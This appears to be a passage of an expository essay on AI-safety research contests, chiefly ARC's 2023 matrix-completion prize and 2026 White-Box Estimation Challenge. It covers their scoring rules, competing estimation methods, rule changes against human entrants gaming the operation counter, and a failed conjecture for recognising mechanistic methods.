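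We can't tell from the number of entries whether the panel put people off. The two contests received 118 submissions in a little over five months, after the organisers moved the deadline from March to May 2023. ELK received 197 proposals in about six weeks, with a lower maximum prize. But ELK also differed from them in its subject, its publicity and what it asked people to write. For a while, the Awards' website and official rules also gave different word limits for essays, 500 in one and 1,000 in the other, and different rules on whether one person could enter more than once. The totals also don't show how many entrants were established researchers.

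Koen Holtman, who claimed to have largely solved the technical side of corrigibility, had a different complaint. He had experience in alignment, but outside the panel's part of the field. He thought the organisers might offend working researchers by using the name "research contest" for 500-word essays that students would screen first. He also associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that only a scientific revolution could solve alignment. He considered this a minority view by then, and wondered what would happen to less radical proposals.

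At least one prize-winning entry, the language-model tests by Ethan Perez and his colleagues, needed no such revolution. But that entry measured a problem, while Holtman was asking about proposed solutions. The published results cover only the winners and honourable mentions, so outsiders can't check whether the judges passed over a practical design for not being ambitious enough.

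## Can a written test replace the author's judgement?

When a contest has a written test, entrants and onlookers can check the verdicts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has used such tests in two contests since ELK. In 2023 it asked for an algorithm or a proof, and in 2026 it had a computer score programs. In a footnote to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC says its earlier prizes were for problems either more educational or less central to its research. The 2026 contest was therefore its first attempt to use a written test for a problem near the centre of its work.

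### Two questions about incomplete matrices

The 2023 contest was about matrices (grids of numbers) with many entries missing. A symmetric matrix *M* is positive semidefinite if *v*ᵀ*Mv* is at least zero for every vector *v*. Tables of correlations always have this property. Suppose a table covers four measurements and gives a correlation of 0.9 between the first and second, the second and third, and the third and fourth. The correlation between the first and fourth must then be at least about 0.22. If the table lists 0 instead, no values for the two missing correlations can make it positive semidefinite.

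The Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions:

- Given *m* entries of an *n* × *n* matrix, including the diagonal, can an algorithm tell in time Õ(*nm*) whether some choice of the missing entries makes the matrix positive semidefinite?
- Given an *n* × *n* matrix *A* and *m* entries of *AA*ᵀ, where *m* is at least proportional to *n*, can an algorithm find a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with those entries in time Õ(*nm*)?

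The symbol Õ means that the running time may include extra factors that grow only with the logarithm of *n*, the precision or the largest entry. Each entry of *AA*ᵀ takes about *n* multiplications, so *nm* is roughly the number of multiplications needed to compute the *m* given entries. The full matrix *AA*ᵀ is always positive semidefinite and would be a correct answer, but it takes too long to compute. If *n* is one million and *m* is ten million, *nm* is 10¹³, while the schoolbook method needs about 10¹⁸ multiplications for the full matrix.

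An entrant could also win by showing that no algorithm is that fast, using any hardness assumption from the published literature. ARC expected a correct solution to be about as easy to verify as a paper at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. It could reject a solution that it couldn't understand after asking for more detail, and it warned that it might raise its standard if it received more than five incorrect proposals. ARC still had to read the entries, but any specialist could have checked its verdict on a full solution. Specialists would have to agree on what a model knows before they could check a verdict on ELK.

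### What happened when nobody passed

During the contest, Paul Christiano came to suspect that nobody could solve the completion question as written, because of the precision it required. The question allowed an algorithm to accept a matrix slightly short of positive semidefinite, with eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in certain directions) no lower than −*ε*, but it required the running time to grow only with the logarithm of 1/*ε*. Tightening *ε* from a thousandth to a millionth multiplies 1/*ε* by 1,000 but only doubles that logarithm.

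Christiano offered to reward a weaker result as well, an algorithm that distinguishes matrices with no completion from those with a completion whose smallest eigenvalue is at least a set fraction of its largest. The algorithm could give either answer on borderline cases. ARC thus publicly relaxed the requirements for everyone, whereas ELK's requirements could only get stricter during its contest. Christiano also said he didn't expect any new submission to win, and advised people not to start.

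Nobody fully answered either question. The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* lists three awards of $500 each, to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for an analysis posted in a comment, and to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the problem to computing a known quantity called the gamma 2 norm. ARC concluded that it probably wasn't overlooking a simple solution. It guessed that an algorithm whose running time grows with a power of 1/*ε* is possible, but expected even that to be hard to find.

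ARC had offered up to $10,000 under a written standard, and it paid $1,500, all for work that ARC itself judged useful. Even when a question is precise, someone has to judge the entries if none of them fully answers it.

After the contest, ARC relaxed the requirement behind the two questions. It had wanted a way of estimating *v*ᵀ*AA*ᵀ*v* that never gave a negative estimate for any *v*, since the quantity is a sum of squares and can't be negative. ARC now expected this to be too difficult, so it was willing to accept estimates that might be negative for some unexamined *v*, provided they stopped being negative once somebody supplied a proof for that *v*. A related result proved by Eric Neyman supported this change. Only ARC could decide whether its research still needed such an algorithm, although any specialist could have confirmed that a proposed one worked.

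### Predicting an average

The White-Box Estimation Challenge, which ARC ran with the contest platform AIcrowd, doesn't require anyone to read a proof. An entrant submits a program that receives the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The program has to predict the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. An input *X* is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the layers compute

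*h*₀ = *X*, *h*ₗ = max(0, *W*ₗ*h*ₗ₋₁).

Nobody has an exact formula for the averages, so the organisers estimate them by running each network on an enormous number of inputs.

AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* sets out the score. Let *E* be the mean squared error of the predictions, *C* the computation that the program used and *B* the budget. The score on one network is

*E* × max(*c*, *C*/*B*),

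and lower is better. The floor *c* limits how much an entrant can gain by using very little computation. If a program goes over budget, the grader replaces its predictions with zeros.

In Phase 2, the final phase, each network has 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. Passing one input through one layer takes 1,024 × 1,024 multiplications and about as many additions, or 2²¹ operations. A pass through all 16 layers takes 2²⁵ operations, about 34 million. The budget is 2⁴¹ operations, enough for 2¹⁶ passes, or about 65,000. A program that runs the network on 65,000 random inputs and averages the results is therefore the baseline to beat.

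Using fewer inputs doesn't help such a program. With *N* inputs, its expected squared error is *V*/*N*, where *V* measures how much the activations vary between inputs. If the budget covers *K* inputs, *C*/*B* is *N*/*K*, so above the floor the score is

(*V*/*N*) × (*N*/*K*) = *V*/*K*.

Halving the number of inputs doubles the error and halves the other factor, so the score stays the same. To improve the score, an entrant has to get more accuracy from each operation.

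This formula predicts the actual baseline quite well. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey written with help from a language model, reports one entrant's estimate that *V* was about 0.0405 in Phase 1. Dividing that by 65,000 gives 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports an observed score of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling.

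### The methods that scored well

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) let entrants use any method, but it strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic, meaning that they produce an estimate "without running the model even once" (Hilton, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, 2026). ARC's own method calculates the cumulants of each layer's activations (their means, variances and higher-order statistics) from those of the layer before. It beats sampling on wide networks but breaks down as networks get deeper.

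The networks in Phase 1 had 32 layers, and the best methods for them tended to be variations on sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how one entrant started with an analytic method, found that it did worse than plain sampling, and switched to an improved sampler that scored 23 times better. Others replaced the random inputs with a fixed set spread evenly over all directions, since random inputs leave gaps and clusters by chance.

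Team Puffi submitted entries of both kinds, so its results allow a direct comparison. The table gives public Phase 1 scores in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Entry | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi, cumulant entry | Tracks cumulants with a new way of compressing them | 16.5 |
| Plain sampling | Random inputs | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread inputs | 1.6 |
| Team Puffi, sampling entry | Evenly spread inputs and an analytic correction | 0.9 |

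Someone looking only at the leaderboard would have dismissed the cumulant entry, which scored about 18 times worse than the team's other entry and worse than plain sampling. But according to jamesrahenry, it was the first structural advance on ARC's method since the survey called that approach uncompetitive. On a test set of 30 networks, its error in the last layer was 77% lower than that of ARC's method. It also beat a more elaborate version of ARC's method with roughly a two-hundredth of the compute.

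ARC's expectation was about the best possible programs, so the weakness of mechanistic methods in Phase 1 doesn't refute it. Another entrant, trim_qewas, gave a program the true means and covariances at every layer, which no contestant could have known. The program would have scored about 0.55 on the scale in the table. That is better than Team Puffi's sampling entry, but no method that tracks only means and covariances could do better.

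### Why ARC kept some prizes for itself to judge

AIcrowd advertised $150,000 in prizes across the two phases. Of this, $120,000 depends on scores alone, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards the remaining $30,000 at its discretion, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) says the discretionary money is for the method that most improves ARC's understanding of white-box estimation, which means estimating a network's behaviour from its internals.

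ARC wants methods for estimating the average activations of random networks because it hopes to adapt them to trained networks, where it wants to find dangerous behaviour that is too rare to show up in testing. A program that tries 65,000 random inputs has only about a 6% chance of hitting a failure that occurs on one input in a million. Such a program could win the score prize without bringing ARC any closer to detecting the failure.

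ARC is therefore less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or careful performance optimisation. For example, the entrant pranay212 rearranged the arithmetic to cut the counted operations by about 7%, and the score improved by about 7.5% with almost no change in accuracy. This was a real gain under the rules, but we learn nothing new about the network from it. ARC makes an exception for clever sampling that relies on an interesting observation about a network's structure.

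ARC treats AI-written code similarly. It encourages entrants to use language models and says it cares about the quality of an idea however they obtained it. But it is less interested in code that a model has optimised until nobody can follow it. Entrants must disclose how much of their code and text a model wrote, and label any explanation they haven't checked. ARC may skip an entry if it notices dubious claims stated confidently.

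These criteria still leave ARC with a lot to decide that the score can't settle. ARC plans to read the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries first and reward the one in which new mechanistic ideas improved performance most. Team Puffi's cumulant entry is much more mechanistic than its sampling entry, but ARC might not read about it early because it ranks low. It also uses coefficients fitted to 160 public networks, which ARC might see as tuned constants. The sampling entry also has a mechanistic part, the analytic correction, which reduced its final error by 17.6%.

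The discretionary prizes also gave entrants a reason to explain their work. The original forum post of *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented. The post attributes the lack of documentation to the incentives, since "score prizes reward silence". A team that published a strong method in August would have helped its rivals in Phase 2.

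ARC could hardly have judged all 1,405 submissions itself, since reading them at an hour each would take one person 35 weeks. Many were presumably minor revisions by the same teams, but the automatic grader still had to score them all. It also let people enter without first convincing ARC that their work was worth reading.

When entrants do explain their methods, the leaderboard can't show whether the explanations are right. Team Puffi and another entrant, ely2sh, both examined sets of evenly spread inputs built from 128 groups of perpendicular directions and measured the effect of adding a missing 129th group. It reduced the error by about 19% in Team Puffi's test and about 0.9% in ely2sh's. They used different networks and corrections, but jamesrahenry thinks the two figures can't describe the same thing. Both entrants could score well without settling the disagreement, but anyone who wants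 to build on the method needs to know the answer.

### Changing the test

ARC and AIcrowd also changed the test between phases. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) list the changes. The number of passes in the table is approximate.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
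| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget in operations | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Budget in passes | 65,000 | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| Computation outside the official counter | Costs extra | Costs extra | Banned |
| Score prizes | None | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Discretionary prize | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

In the warm-up, the leading programs seemed to be variants of ARC's cumulant method combined with small learned networks. ARC then made the contest's networks four times deeper, expecting this to reward mechanistic ideas that went beyond the basic method, but sampling did best. For Phase 2, ARC made the networks wider and shallower, which AIcrowd said was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. In September, at least one cumulant-based program was fairly close to the leaders' accuracy on the public leaderboard, though it used more computation.

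So the shape of the network, which ARC chose, strongly influenced which kind of idea did well. The computer applied the test impartially in every phase, but when the results moved away from the intended problem, ARC rewrote the test to bring them back, much as it had added counterexamples to its list during the ELK contest. This was fairer than a judge quietly changing standards, because everyone could read the new rules and had weeks to adapt to them.

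Other changes dealt with ways entrants might get around the test. ARC had warned from the start that people could hack flopscope, the library that counts operations, for example by altering the counts in memory. In Phase 1, a program could do arithmetic outside flopscope, with a penalty based on the time it took. Phase 2 bans this and allows only 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping. AIcrowd lists prohibited techniques and says that anything else with the same effect also breaks the rules. Entrants may include data files, but ARC can disqualify an entry if it judges that a file isn't genuine data. A person reviews whatever the automated checks leave unresolved.

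That human review may have affected the top rankings. According to jamesrahenry, two Phase 1 entries had scores far better than any published technique could explain, and a final rescoring "removed, not explained" them. He doesn't say what the entries did. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, another participant, marius_binner, noticed that one submission used the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones, and asked whether entrants could tune their programs to the public set. An organiser replied that the prizes would depend only on a re-run with new, unseen networks.

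The fresh networks prevent that kind of tuning without requiring anyone to judge the entrant's intentions, but they don't correct mistakes in the counter. During Phase 2, participants reported several possible counting errors in flopscope. The organisers planned to fix some of them and rescore the affected entries before letting teams choose which submissions to put forward. Entries closed on 17 October 2026, four weeks later than first planned, and one entrant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. Because the prizes depend on the private re-run, the public scores are better evidence of how the methods compare than of who won.

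### Could a test recognise a mechanistic method?

ARC had hoped to turn part of its remaining judgement into a formal test as well. Without a formal definition of "mechanistic", it couldn't simply use a computer to search for mechanistic methods. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a conjecture that might have given ARC a substitute.

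The conjecture concerns how quickly an estimate improves. Roughly, it involves adding up a method's squared error over larger and larger budgets. For plain sampling this gives

*V*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which grows without limit. If the error shrank in proportion to 1/*N*² instead of 1/*N*, the total would stay below 1.65*V*. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic method with a finite total. If so, it might have found mechanistic methods simply by having AI systems search for methods with finite totals, a property that needs no opinion about what "mechanistic" means.

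ARC found such methods for several kinds of problem, including estimating the fraction of possible assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But after about six months, just before ARC planned to release its paper, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean and concluded that it was a fundamental obstacle, not a loophole in the wording. ARC still believes its central conjecture, which only requires a mechanistic method to match sampling.

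The proposed test also had a flaw independent of the counterexample. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which use evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, aren't mechanistic, but they often have finite totals too. Entrants had already used such methods to get some of the best published scores in Phase 1. ARC could recognise that these methods weren't what it wanted, but neither the contest's score nor the proposed test ruled them out.

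Hilton and colleagues still sometimes give AI systems the finite total as a rough target. But they think spending about a person-year on the conjecture was a strategic mistake, mainly because AI systems would predictably have a good chance of solving such a formal problem before long. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. Entrants and AI systems can now do much of the work of improving a score that ARC has written down. ARC still has to decide what the score should measure and notice when a high-scoring method doesn't help with the problem it cares about.
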